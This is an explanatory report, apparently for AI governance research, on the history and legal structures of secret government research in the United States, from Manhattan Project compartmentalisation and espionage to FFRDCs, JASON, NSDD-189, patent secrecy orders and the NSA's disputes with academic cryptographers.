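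When Bacher joined, he handed in a resignation that would take effect on the day the laboratory became military. Bethe came to head the theoretical division. Rabi stayed at MIT and acted as a consultant. The date in the letter passed and the dangerous work began, but Groves never again raised the idea of making the laboratory military. Soldiers worked at Los Alamos, but none of the scientists Oppenheimer had recruited put on a uniform.

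The physicists won because Groves could not replace them, and because they already had important war work they could go on doing. Even so, Oppenheimer recruited only 15 of the 33 physicists he sought.

### Compartmentalisation and the open laboratory

Scientists had started the secrecy themselves. In 1939 refugee physicists in the United States asked their colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission because they feared Germany would use the results. The Americans refused at first, but in 1940 a committee of the National Research Council persuaded most of them. NDRC and OSRD then compartmentalised the research, and the Army extended the policy to almost everything else. It cut up the blueprints for the plants so that no one could see the overall design, and it had plant managers divide their orders for raw materials among several suppliers. At Y-12 it gave workers a plausible but false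 account of what they were making, and many learned the truth from the radio after Hiroshima.

Groves applied the need-to-know rule strictly in the laboratories. He thought it improved efficiency as well as security, because it kept people from letting their curiosity distract them from the project. Many scientists thought the opposite. Edward Condon, who came from Westinghouse to be Oppenheimer's deputy, left Los Alamos after about a month, largely because of the policy. He compared working under it to doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back".

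Oppenheimer wanted open discussion within his laboratory because designing a bomb meant combining nuclear physics, chemistry, metallurgy and explosives, and a change in one group's results could upset another group's plans. In March 1943 he invited Fermi to a three-week conference to plan the programme, writing that earlier work had been so compartmentalised that everyone would gain from "a leisurely and thorough discussion" (Oppenheimer, 1943, *Oppenheimer's Invitation to Fermi*). The laboratory later held a regular colloquium where scientific staff heard about one another's problems.

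Groves disliked this but put up with it. He could not easily object, because under the February letter the guards at Los Alamos were to enforce the precautions that the scientific director thought necessary. Los Alamos was also remote and fenced, and from late 1943 censors read its mail. The Army had so much control over what left the site that it could allow more talk inside.

Information moved much less freely between sites than within them. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on what Chicago and Los Alamos could share. The sites could exchange only information that would help the work at both, and only through people named in the agreement. They could not share anything about production piles, weapons or timetables. To discuss the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a chosen group leader had to travel to Chicago. Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worried that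 the rules might prove too strict.

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had helped to start the project by drafting a letter to Roosevelt with Albert Einstein in 1939, made the boldest claim about the delay caused by compartmentalisation. He told Congress after the war that it had kept scientists from seeing that they could make enough uranium-235 for a bomb, and that without it they could have had the material eighteen months earlier. This is hard to test, and Szilard had quarrelled with the project's managers for years. Even if he was right, the delay would have occurred largely under civilian management, because the MAUD Committee had concluded that enough uranium-235 could be made by the summer of 1941, a year before the Army arrived. The Uranium Committee's small budget and slow pace in those years could also explain the delay.

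### How well the secret held

The project kept its secret from the enemy. Counterintelligence agents never found any German or Japanese espionage against it, and most Americans did not know it existed. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or a list of elements that included uranium. They generally complied, although a few stories about mysterious war plants still appeared.

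Congress also knew very little. For more than a year the money came from general Army funds. In February 1944, when project leaders needed at least $600 million for the 1945 fiscal year, Stimson, Bush and General Marshall told three leaders of the House what it was for. In June, Stimson, Bush and the War Department's budget officer told four senators. The seven legislators then got the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for. In February 1945 Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman on the House Appropriations Committee who had heard rumours of waste, demanded to see the plants. Stimson persuaded him to wait, and in May Engel and four other members toured Oak Ridge.

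Spies for the Soviet Union, an ally, were much more successful. In 1943 American agents discovered that Communists at the Berkeley laboratory were passing information to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco, and in 1944 they found another leak at Chicago. The laboratories dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into posts where it could watch them.

The most damaging spies were at Los Alamos, and no one caught them during the war. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who came with the British scientific mission, gave the Soviet Union much of the bomb's technical detail. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, passed information to the Soviets through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Theodore Hall, a physicist who arrived at the laboratory at 18, approached Soviet intelligence on his own initiative in late 1944. American codebreakers later identified him from Soviet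 cables, but the government never prosecuted him, and his spying became public only in the 1990s. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium design, in August 1949.

Replacing Oppenheimer's open seminars with stricter compartments would probably not have stopped Fuchs from spying, because he worked on the theory of the bomb and needed many of its secrets for his own job. Secrets also leaked from Berkeley and Chicago. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from the spying that even security on the level of Los Alamos would not keep rivals in AI far behind.

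Groves knowingly accepted some of the risk because the project was short of trained people. Its leaders weighed each doubtful candidate's loyalty against their usefulness. The best-known case was Oppenheimer, whose wife and brother had been Communists and who had given money to Communist causes. In June 1943 an Army investigator, Boris Pash, reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the party. The next month, Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared "without delay", calling him "absolutely essential to the project". Groves later admitted that no agency responsible only for security would have cleared him. The spies who did the most harm had not attracted similar attention from investigators.

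### Dissent inside the project

Scientists could complain about the management, at least in private. In February 1944, Szilard prepared notes for a talk, *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944), in which he argued that administrators had crippled the work from the start by their attitude to the scientists. Questioning the bomb's purpose was harder, because secrecy prevented anyone from arguing about it in public and compartmentalisation kept most people from knowing enough to argue at all.

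Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British mission, had joined because he feared a German bomb. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up trying to build one, he asked to leave. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He refuted the charge, and they let him go on condition that he did not tell his colleagues why, so his departure could not start a debate. He is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos on moral grounds.

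The Chicago laboratory produced more open dissent. Its main work was finished by 1945, and its scientists had time to think about what would come next. In June a committee under James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, sent Stimson's office a report urging the government to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or a barren island before using it on a city. The committee predicted that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make international control harder. A panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton considered the alternatives that month and reported that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war.

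The project had a channel for scientific advice on the use of the bomb, but the government chose the four advisers, all of whom ran or helped to run the project's laboratories. In July Szilard tried to bypass them with a petition to President Truman. He and 69 others at Chicago asked Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had first published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They sent the petition through official channels, as the rules required. Compton passed it to Nichols, and Nichols passed it to Groves, who held it until 1 August before sending it to Stimson's office. Truman was away at the Potsdam conference and never saw it.

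## What structures carried secret research on after 1945?

When the war ended, the Army controlled the atomic bomb laboratories and plants. Congress gave them to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over on 1 January 1947 and kept the universities and companies that ran them. OSRD was closing down, and the armed services wanted to keep the scientific help it had given them. Over the next fifteen years the government turned its emergency contracts into lasting arrangements and added new ones.

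### The government-owned nuclear laboratory

The state owns and funds a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory, but a university or company runs it and employs the staff. Los Alamos already worked much like this during the war. The United States still designs its nuclear weapons at three such laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the Department of Energy, supervises all three. AI companies now work with these laboratories.

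The government could have made the scientists civil servants, but many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to a contractor's staff, according to *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a background paper for Congress (Gallo, 2026). A contractor that runs a research centre can therefore recruit people whom a government laboratory would struggle to attract.

Under the operating contract, NNSA sets the weapons programme and the budget. The operator appoints the director, hires everyone else, decides how to do the work and charges its costs to the government. Federal employees in an office at the site supervise it from day to day. The three weapons laboratories are also formally required to give the President their own technical opinion each year on whether the country's nuclear weapons are safe and reliable. The Chicago petitioners of 1945 had no such route to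 the President, although the yearly report covers only the condition of the weapons, not their use.

The government pays the operator a fee on top of its costs. Part of the fee may be fixed, and the rest depends on a yearly grade from the government. Triad National Security, the current operator of Los Alamos, earned $35.8 million of a possible $43.5 million in fiscal year 2019, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 24 No. 06*. Of the amount earned, $20.6 million was fixed. The contract is worth about $11.3 billion over its first five years, so the fee was roughly 1.6 per cent of an average year's spending.

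The government's strongest power is to replace the operator. When a contract runs out, NNSA can extend it or invite bids. It owns the site and the equipment, and the staff normally transfer to the new employer, so it can change the management without closing the laboratory. It has no such power over a contractor that owns its premises and can take its scientists elsewhere.

### How the University of California lost sole control of Los Alamos

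The University of California ran Los Alamos alone for more than sixty years without having to bid for the contract. Its position weakened at the end of the 1990s, when the government accused a Los Alamos scientist, Wen Ho Lee, of mishandling nuclear secrets, amid claims that he had spied for China. Most of the case collapsed, and he pleaded guilty to one of 59 charges. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. In 2000 two computer hard drives went missing from the laboratory, and complaints about its handling of money followed.

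From fiscal year 1998 to 2009, Congress's spending acts required the Department of Energy to invite bids for its laboratory contracts unless the Secretary of Energy granted a waiver and justified it in detail. In 2003 the Secretary announced that the Los Alamos contract would go out to bid. The following year the laboratory reported more classified disks missing, and a laser accident partly blinded a student. Work stopped for seven months, which Gallo says cost $370 million. Investigators later concluded that the missing disks had never existed and that the inventory was wrong.

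The university kept a share of the contract by joining Bechtel, an engineering company, and two other firms to form Los Alamos National Security (LANS). In December 2005 LANS beat a joint bid from the University of Texas and the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, as The Vindicator's *University wins contract to run Los Alamos lab* reported. LANS took over in June 2006. Bechtel was to handle day-to-day management and the university the science, according to Physics Today's *LANL has new boss* (2006).

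The new contract also changed the operator's incentives. The university had received about $9 million a year for running the laboratory, while LANS could earn up to $79 million, depending on its performance, according to the American Physical Society (APS 2006). The contract ran for seven years and could be extended by up to 13 more for good performance.

LANS did well at first. In 2008 it won nearly 88 per cent of its incentive fee and an extra year on its contract, according to Bechtel's own announcement (Bechtel 2008). But it failed to meet its safety requirements from fiscal year 2012 to 2015, and the laboratory had to shut down a nuclear facility. In 2014 a drum of waste, wrongly packed at Los Alamos, burst in an underground repository, and NNSA cut LANS's fee. The contract could have lasted until 2026, but it ended in 2018 because LANS had not earned enough extra years.

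NNSA then received four bids and chose Triad, a non-profit partnership of the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and Battelle, a research organisation. A University of California executive told Defense Daily (*Returning Nuke Weapons Lab to Non-Profit Structure Key in Big Contract Win*) that removing the profit motive was key to keeping the university on the management team. He was defending his own side's bid, and the university had also been a partner in the for-profit company.

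It is hard to tell whether either change of operator helped. GAO's *Review of the National Nuclear Security Administration Report on the Los Alamos* (2019) examined NNSA's case for the second change. The competition had cost about $14.8 million, and NNSA expected it to save $76.1 million over ten years but did not explain the assumptions behind that estimate. NNSA also did not explain how the new contract would improve the safety culture, although safety was a main reason for inviting bids. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2022) found that Triad was improving in safety and other areas but still faced challenges. NNSA has extended Triad's contract to October 2028, according to GovConWire's *NNSA Extends Triad National Security's Los Alamos Lab O&M Contract Period* (2022).

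The University of California has been the operator or a partner in it throughout, and most of the staff stayed when the operator changed. Replacing the operator is therefore less disruptive, but it may also change less than the government hopes. The first change raised the fee the operator could earn about ninefold and still ended in safety failures, so a larger fee was clearly not enough to prevent them.

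The university lost sole control of Livermore in 2007, again to a company in which it is a partner. Other operators have kept their contracts. The University of Chicago's company will run Argonne, the successor to the wartime Metallurgical Laboratory, for five more years from October 2026, according to *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026). NNSA has also extended the contract of Sandia's operator, a Honeywell subsidiary, by up to ten years without inviting other bids. The extension could be worth about $63.55 billion, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years*.

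### Federally funded research and development centres

A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) is a research body that an outside organisation runs under a long-term agreement with a sponsoring agency. FFRDC is a legal status, whereas "government-owned, contractor-operated" (GOCO) describes who owns and runs a laboratory. Los Alamos is both an FFRDC and a GOCO laboratory. The research organisation RAND runs FFRDCs for the Pentagon from its own offices, so they are not GOCO laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021) conflated the two when it described every FFRDC as government-owned, and the 2026 edition dropped that description.

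The armed services created many of these centres early in the Cold War because they needed technical advice from people who had nothing to sell them. RAND began in 1946 as an Air Force project inside Douglas Aircraft and became an independent non-profit two years later. MIT set up Lincoln Laboratory in 1951 to work on air defence. In 1960 the Air Force helped found the Aerospace Corporation, after companies complained that a firm supervising Air Force missile contracts could also compete for them. A federal science council gave the centres their present name in 1967.

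The section on *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (FFRDCs) in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rules for buying goods and services, allows an agency to use an FFRDC for a special long-term need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. The centre gets more access than a normal contractor to the government's data, staff and facilities. It also gets access to suppliers' data, including commercial secrets. In return, it must act in the public interest, be objective and independent, have no organisational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsoring agency.

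The rules on *Sponsoring agreements* also forbid an FFRDC to compete with other organisations for federal contracts, except a contract to run an FFRDC. Otherwise, companies bidding to build a military satellite, for example, would not show their secrets to the FFRDC engineers helping the Air Force judge the designs, because those engineers might bid against them the next year. The ban does not cover the rest of the parent organisation, so MIT, for example, can still compete for research money that Lincoln Laboratory cannot.

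Each sponsoring agreement sets out the centre's mission, whether it may work for anyone else, and what happens to its assets if the relationship ends. The agreement lasts up to five years, but the sponsor can renew it after a review, and sponsors often keep renewing for decades. RAND has run its Air Force centre since 1946, and Battelle has operated the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory under the same contract since 1964. The regulation encourages long relationships because they help centres attract good staff and learn the sponsor's needs. These features have led some people to propose an FFRDC for AI.

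The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) has 41 centres. Three non-profit organisations run 13 of them: MITRE runs six, RAND four and the Institute for Defense Analyses three. One of the institute's centres does communications and computing research for the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking agency. Some other centres on the list, such as the National Solar Observatory, do open science.

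Twelve agencies sponsor the 41 centres, led by the Department of Energy with 16 and the Pentagon with 10. Gallo counts 26 research laboratories, ten centres for studies and analysis, and five for systems engineering, which means helping an agency to specify and test complex equipment. The centres spent over $31 billion of federal research money in fiscal year 2024. The three nuclear weapons laboratories accounted for about a third of it, with Sandia spending $4.6 billion, Los Alamos $3.9 billion and Livermore $2.2 billion. RAND's Air Force centre spent $48 million. FFRDCs performed 5 per cent of federally funded research in 1953 and 17 per cent in 2024.

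### Three complaints about the centres

Critics have complained for decades that agencies supervise FFRDCs badly. In 1992 a Senate subcommittee blamed a "patchwork" of financial controls for the waste or misuse of millions of dollars. GAO has listed the Department of Energy's contract management as a high risk for waste and fraud since the early 1990s, although it narrowed the warning in 2009 to nuclear clean-up and NNSA. In 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon office in charge of the Defense Department's FFRDCs did not receive yearly information on how well the centres performed.

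In response, the Department of Energy has had its laboratories collect more evidence on their own performance, which federal staff then check. Others think the department already supervises too much. Three think tanks of different political leanings argued in 2013 that hundreds of officials at its site offices were adding delay and cost by second-guessing routine decisions. They wanted the government to set the goals, leave the methods to the laboratories and dismiss operators that failed. Both complaints can be true, because an agency can check thousands of small decisions and still know little about the quality of the research.

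A second complaint is that FFRDCs receive contracts without competing for them, because federal law exempts them from the usual requirement. In 1997 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, called the lack of competition for much of their work unjustified. The trade association for government service companies argues that its members can now do the systems engineering as well as the centres can, without conflicts of interest. The association has a commercial interest in the work, but it accepts that FFRDCs have laboratories and test facilities that its members lack. In 2016 the Defense Business Board, a group of business leaders who advise the Pentagon, said that companies could supply most of the technical services, but that an FFRDC was often the better choice where the work involved conflicts of interest or rivals' confidential data, or required long experience.

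The Department of Energy has repeatedly held competitions to choose who runs its centres. In 2009 it concluded that most new operators had not outperformed the old ones, and that any improvements might have come without a competition. Each competition took about 18 months of staff time and cost a bidder $3 million to $5 million. The department had reason to want fewer competitions, but its experience at Los Alamos is consistent with its conclusion. It now decides case by case whether to hold one. The Pentagon has kept awarding contracts without competition, and responded to criticism by making its reviews before renewal more thorough.

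The last complaint is that centres grow beyond their mission. A centre with good staff and privileged access can easily find new customers, including some whose work a company could have done. The Department of Energy requires an in-depth review when outside work at one of its science laboratories exceeds 20 per cent of the laboratory's operating budget. Since 1993 Congress has barred the Pentagon from creating new FFRDCs, and it caps the staff time the Pentagon can buy from existing ones. Pentagon officials say that demand far exceeds the cap and that they have to postpone work to later years. The cap does not cover work for other agencies, so it limits the Pentagon's use of the centres more than it limits their growth.

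### University-affiliated research centres

The Pentagon created the category of university-affiliated research centre (UARC) in 1996, three years after Congress stopped it from setting up new FFRDCs. A UARC is a university unit with a long-term defence contract to maintain a particular research capability. Some of the laboratories are much older than the category. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, one of the largest, began in 1942 as an OSRD project to develop the proximity fuse, which explodes a shell when it comes near its target. In July 2026 the laboratory won a $199 million contract for work on Sentinel, the Air Force's next nuclear missile, according to *Johns Hopkins APL Secures $199M Air Force Sentinel Contract* (Jamison, 2026).

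A university-affiliated research centre (UARC) has many of the same duties as a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), such as staying independent and avoiding conflicts of interest, and it also gets access to sensitive information. But a UARC must belong to a university, education must be part of its mission, and it has more freedom to compete for other contracts. No statute defines UARCs. A senior Pentagon official approves each new centre after a competition, and the sponsoring service can then usually give it more than $6 million a year without inviting other bids.

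The Pentagon also supervises UARCs less closely than FFRDCs. It must approve every task for one of its FFRDCs before the work goes on contract, but leaves oversight of each UARC to the military service or agency that sponsors it. The number of UARCs rose from 13 in 2021 to 15 in 2026. The ban on new FFRDCs may have encouraged this, since a UARC is the nearest substitute. Federal funding for individual UARCs ranged from $355,000 to $963 million in fiscal year 2023.

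A university that does secret research gets steady money and important problems, but it also has to defend the work to its students and staff. Protests in the late 1960s drove some universities to give up their military laboratories.

### JASON, the cleared advisory group

The government also wanted advice from leading academics who would never take a full-time defence job. A group of young physicists set up JASON in 1960 with Pentagon money. Its members kept their university posts, held high-level clearances and met for several weeks each summer to study technical problems for the Pentagon and other agencies. JASON has usually had between 30 and 60 members. Non-profit organisations handled the contract and the members' pay, first the Institute for Defense Analyses and later MITRE.

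Unusually, JASON chose its own new members and could decline a study that a sponsor proposed. Because the members had careers elsewhere, they could give unwelcome answers without risking their main income. In 1966 they reported that the bombing of North Vietnam had had no measurable effect on the North's ability to support the war in the South. They proposed a barrier of electronic sensors instead, and the Pentagon built part of it but continued the bombing. In 1995 a JASON study concluded that the United States could keep its nuclear weapons reliable without test explosions, which helped President Clinton decide to support a complete test ban.

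The sponsor's control over the money limited this independence. In 2002 the Pentagon's advanced research agency stopped sponsoring JASON after the group refused to accept members the agency had picked, and another Pentagon office took over. In 2019 the Pentagon decided not to renew the main contract, and NNSA stepped in to fund the group. JASON could therefore choose its own members only as long as some agency still wanted its advice. It was also suited to problems that a few people could analyse in a summer, and could not have built anything.

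### Company programmes under special access

For some projects, the government wanted a machine built quickly and its existence kept secret, so it hired companies and gave very few people access. The CIA was already working this way in the 1950s, before there were formal rules on special access programmes. Congress had allowed the agency's director to authorise secret spending on his signature alone, without the usual accounts, so the agency could hide a large contract.

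Lockheed's Skunk Works, officially its Advanced Development Projects division, became the best-known organisation for secret work. Kelly Johnson, an aircraft designer, started it in 1943 to build a jet fighter. In late 1954 the CIA gave him the job of building the U-2, a spy plane that could fly above Soviet air defences. It first flew in August 1955. Johnson's rules called for one manager with almost complete control, a very small team, few reports, and an equally small government office. The customer specified how high and how far the aircraft had to fly, and left the design to Lockheed.

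CORONA, the first American spy satellite programme, relied on several companies working under the joint direction of the CIA and the Air Force. President Eisenhower approved it in 1958. Lockheed built the spacecraft and put the parts together, Itek designed the camera, Eastman Kodak supplied the film and General Electric made the capsule that carried the film back to Earth. The government told the public that the launches belonged to a scientific programme called Discoverer. The first dozen attempts failed, but in August 1960 a capsule returned with film that covered more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined. The government kept CORONA secret until 1995, 23 years after its last flight.

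CORONA survived its early failures partly because Eisenhower kept supporting it and few people knew enough to demand that he cancel it. Secrecy can also protect a bad project. The Navy's A-12, a stealth attack aircraft developed by two other companies under special access, ran far over budget and behind schedule before the Secretary of Defense cancelled it in 1991. Critics argued that secrecy had kept out people who might have challenged the contractors' optimistic reports. The Skunk Works' record is impressive, but its methods relied on small teams and a customer who knew exactly what the machine had to do.

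### Who controls the work in each form?

In all five forms, the government decides how to use the results and controls the publication of anything secret. The forms differ mainly in who owns the facilities, who employs the scientists and how much say the scientists have over the problems they work on.

| Form | Who owns the facility and results? | Who employs the scientists? | Who sets the research? | Who decides on publication? | Who decides on use? |
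|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GOCO nuclear laboratory** | Government owns the site and controls the weapons data | The operator, which the government can replace | NNSA sets the weapons programme; the laboratory chooses the methods | Government for secret work; laboratory staff publish open science after review | President and armed forces |
| **FFRDC outside government premises** | Often the operator owns the premises; the agreement settles the assets | The operator | The sponsor approves the tasks; the centre chooses the methods | Sponsor for secret and sensitive work | Sponsor |
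| **UARC** | Usually the university; the contract divides the results | The university | The sponsor, but the centre can seek other work | Sponsor for secret work; university for most of the rest | Sponsor |
| **JASON** | No laboratory; the sponsor receives a report | Mostly the members' own universities | Sponsors propose studies; members choose among them | Sponsor | Sponsor |
| **Company programme under special access** | Usually the company owns the plant and the government owns the machine | The company | Government sets the performance; the company designs the machine | Government, sometimes after decades | CIA or armed forces |

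## Who decides whether university and private research is secret?

When the government pays for secret research, it can control publication through the contract. It has less power over a university that refuses such contracts, and even less over scientists who never took its money. Universities, inventors, journalists and mathematicians have all tested that power since the 1960s. Their disputes show how far the government could go in making private AI research secret.

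### The campus disputes of 1969–73

Several large universities resumed secret research during the Korean War. By 1969 MIT was running two big military laboratories, which accounted for about half of its budget. Lincoln Laboratory, the air defence centre, was well outside Cambridge, while the Instrumentation Laboratory, under the engineer Charles Stark Draper, was next to the campus. The Instrumentation Laboratory designed the guidance systems for the Apollo Moon missions and the Navy's Polaris and Poseidon missiles. Poseidon could carry several warheads aimed at separate targets, so opponents of the arms race and of the Vietnam War campaigned mainly against this laboratory.

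MIT's president, Howard Johnson, asked a panel led by William Pounds, the dean of the management school, what to do about the two laboratories. The majority wanted to keep both, move them towards civilian work and set up a committee to review their projects. Noam Chomsky, the linguist and anti-war campaigner, was on the panel and also opposed separating them from MIT. He thought the weapons work would carry on where nobody at MIT could see it.

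In November 1969 protesters picketed the Instrumentation Laboratory and riot police cleared them away. MIT could not find enough civilian money to replace the missile contracts, and Draper did not want to give them up. In May 1970 Johnson announced that MIT would part with the laboratory. It became an independent non-profit, the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, in July 1973, and later designed guidance for the Trident missile. MIT kept Lincoln, which was off campus and mainly developed new technology rather than designing parts for missiles about to enter service.

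At Stanford, students occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory for nine days in April 1969 because its staff did classified research on electronic warfare. The faculty senate then voted to end secret research on campus. The protesters also wanted Stanford to tighten its control of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation that the university's trustees had founded in 1946, and stop its war work. The trustees instead gave up control of SRI, which became independent in 1970, agreed to pay Stanford a share of its revenue, and continued to work for the Pentagon.

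The protests therefore changed the scientists' employer more than their work. They also showed that a university could refuse secret work if it was willing to lose the income. No law required MIT or Stanford to keep a military laboratory, and the government could keep using the same people under a new employer.

University policies still differ. Stanford refuses research that requires secrecy and does not let sponsors veto publication, although it accepts short delays while a sponsor checks a paper for confidential information. Its rules also prevent professors from supporting a case for promotion with work that their reviewers cannot read. MIT normally keeps classified research off its campus but lets its staff do it at Lincoln Laboratory. A faculty committee under Sheila Widnall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, recommended in 2002 that MIT continue this arrangement. Pennsylvania State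 University accepts classified Navy work at its Applied Research Laboratory, a university-affiliated research centre (UARC). The laboratory began in 1945, when Penn State took over a torpedo research group that Harvard no longer wanted.

### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring military technology from open American research. In August 1982 authors withdrew more than 100 unclassified papers from an optical engineering conference in San Diego, some at the last minute, because the Pentagon objected. The authors had no classified contract to consult, so they could not have known that the Pentagon would object.

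The same year, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that the Soviet Union had gained a good deal of American technology, but very little of it through universities or open scientific publication. The panel recommended leaving most university research unrestricted.

President Reagan largely adopted this view in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in September 1985. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. Its central rule is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the funding agency must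 classify it. Officials should decide whether to classify research before they award the money, and must periodically review grants and contracts afterwards.

If an agency wants to fund a university study of how to detect tampering in an AI model's training data, the directive lets it classify the project before the award, and the university can then accept or refuse the project. If the agency leaves the project unclassified, it may not tell the researchers halfway through that their results are too sensitive to publish, unless it classifies the work at that point or a statute gives it another power.

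The exception for statutes matters because of export controls, the laws on sending military and sensitive technology abroad. Under these laws, explaining a controlled technology to a foreign student in the United States can count as an export. The regulations exempt fundamental research, but a university can lose the exemption if it lets a sponsor restrict publication. A clause giving the sponsor a veto over publication could therefore also affect which students may work on the project. This gives universities a practical reason to reject such clauses, even if they do not object to military work.

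NSDD-189 is a presidential policy that Congress did not write into law, so a president can replace it. George W. Bush's national security adviser confirmed in November 2001 that it still applied, and in 2010 the Pentagon issued guidance reinforcing it. It covers only federally funded work, so it does not apply to research that a company pays for itself.

### Secrecy orders on patents

Since the First World War, the US government has had the power to order private inventors to keep their inventions secret. Congress made this power permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The Patent Office screens every application and shows the sensitive ones to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order, and it withholds the patent for as long as the order lasts.

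An order lasts up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. An inventor who violates it can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation for the damage an order causes, but they have to prove the damage, which is difficult when they were never allowed to sell the product. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s. Most covered inventions made with government money, but each year the government also issues some orders, known as "John Doe" orders, against private inventors.

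The Act lets the government silence an inventor who has no contract with it, but only if the inventor applies for a patent. It does not cover scientists who publish a discovery without applying for one, or companies that keep a method as a trade secret. If an AI developer never tries to patent its training methods, the Patent Office has no application to screen.

### Nuclear secrets outside the government

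The Atomic Energy Act makes no exception for private work in its rules on Restricted Data, the "born secret" category of nuclear information. In 1969 KMS Industries, a Michigan company, began its own research on using lasers to start nuclear fusion. The Atomic Energy Commission held that the subject overlapped with the design of hydrogen bombs. KMS was able to continue only after it signed a contract in 1971 that put its privately funded research under the Commission's secrecy rules. The company did not go to court, so no judge decided whether the Commission was entitled to require this.

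The one court test came in 1979, when the government asked a federal court to stop *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, the freelance journalist who wrote it, had no security clearance. He had worked out the design from published material, interviews and tours of nuclear plants, and he wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate on nuclear weapons. The government argued that the article still contained Restricted Data.

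This was a request for a prior restraint, a ban on speech imposed before publication. American courts presume that such bans violate the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

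In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren forbade publication of the hydrogen bomb article, ruling that the case differed from that of the Pentagon Papers. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, although he did not think it would let anyone build one at home. He also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly allows the government to ask for such an injunction. Congress had passed no similar law covering the Pentagon Papers.

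The secret information became public while the case was still in court. A researcher working for the defence found a report containing hydrogen bomb information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put it by mistake. In September a newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

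The case settled little, because Warren's ruling does not bind other courts and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). The rule still stands because nobody has brought a case that would overturn it. The lawsuit drew attention to the information the government wanted to hide and encouraged others to publish it.

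### The cryptographers and the National Security Agency

Until the 1970s, governments did almost all research in cryptography, the study of codes and encryption. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a method that let two people communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. Three MIT researchers followed with a practical system in 1977. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, feared that other countries would adopt encryption it could not break.

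The National Security Agency (NSA) had no clear way to stop academics from publishing. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote privately to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, the engineers' professional body, warning that papers and talks on cryptography might break weapons export rules. At a conference that October, Hellman presented work by two of his graduate students himself, because Stanford's lawyers thought a professor would be easier to defend than a student.

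In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that it would be unconstitutional to use the export rules to make scientists get a licence before sharing ideas they had developed privately. Such a requirement would be a prior restraint on speech. The advice did not bind the courts, but it made a prosecution much less likely.

Patents gave NSA another way to keep research secret. In the same year, at its request, the Patent Office put a secrecy order on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. His university protested publicly, and the government lifted the order within months. A group of private inventors in Seattle also had a secrecy order on their voice scrambler lifted after complaining to the press. Research funding was a third way. In 1980 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that funds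 university science, told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the MIT system, that NSA wanted to pay for part of his research. He objected because he feared NSA would then control what he could publish.

Admiral Bobby Inman, NSA's director, had asked for talks with the researchers and suggested that Congress might need to pass a law like the one on atomic energy. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group of academics and NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system. Authors would send their papers to NSA before publication, NSA would explain any changes it wanted, and the authors could ignore its requests. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented, arguing that even voluntary review was unnecessary and would harm research.

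The NSA began reviewing papers on this basis, and academic cryptography continued to grow. The compromise let the agency see new work early without a court battle it might have lost. The law remained as uncertain as before, and Congress never passed the statute Inman had suggested.

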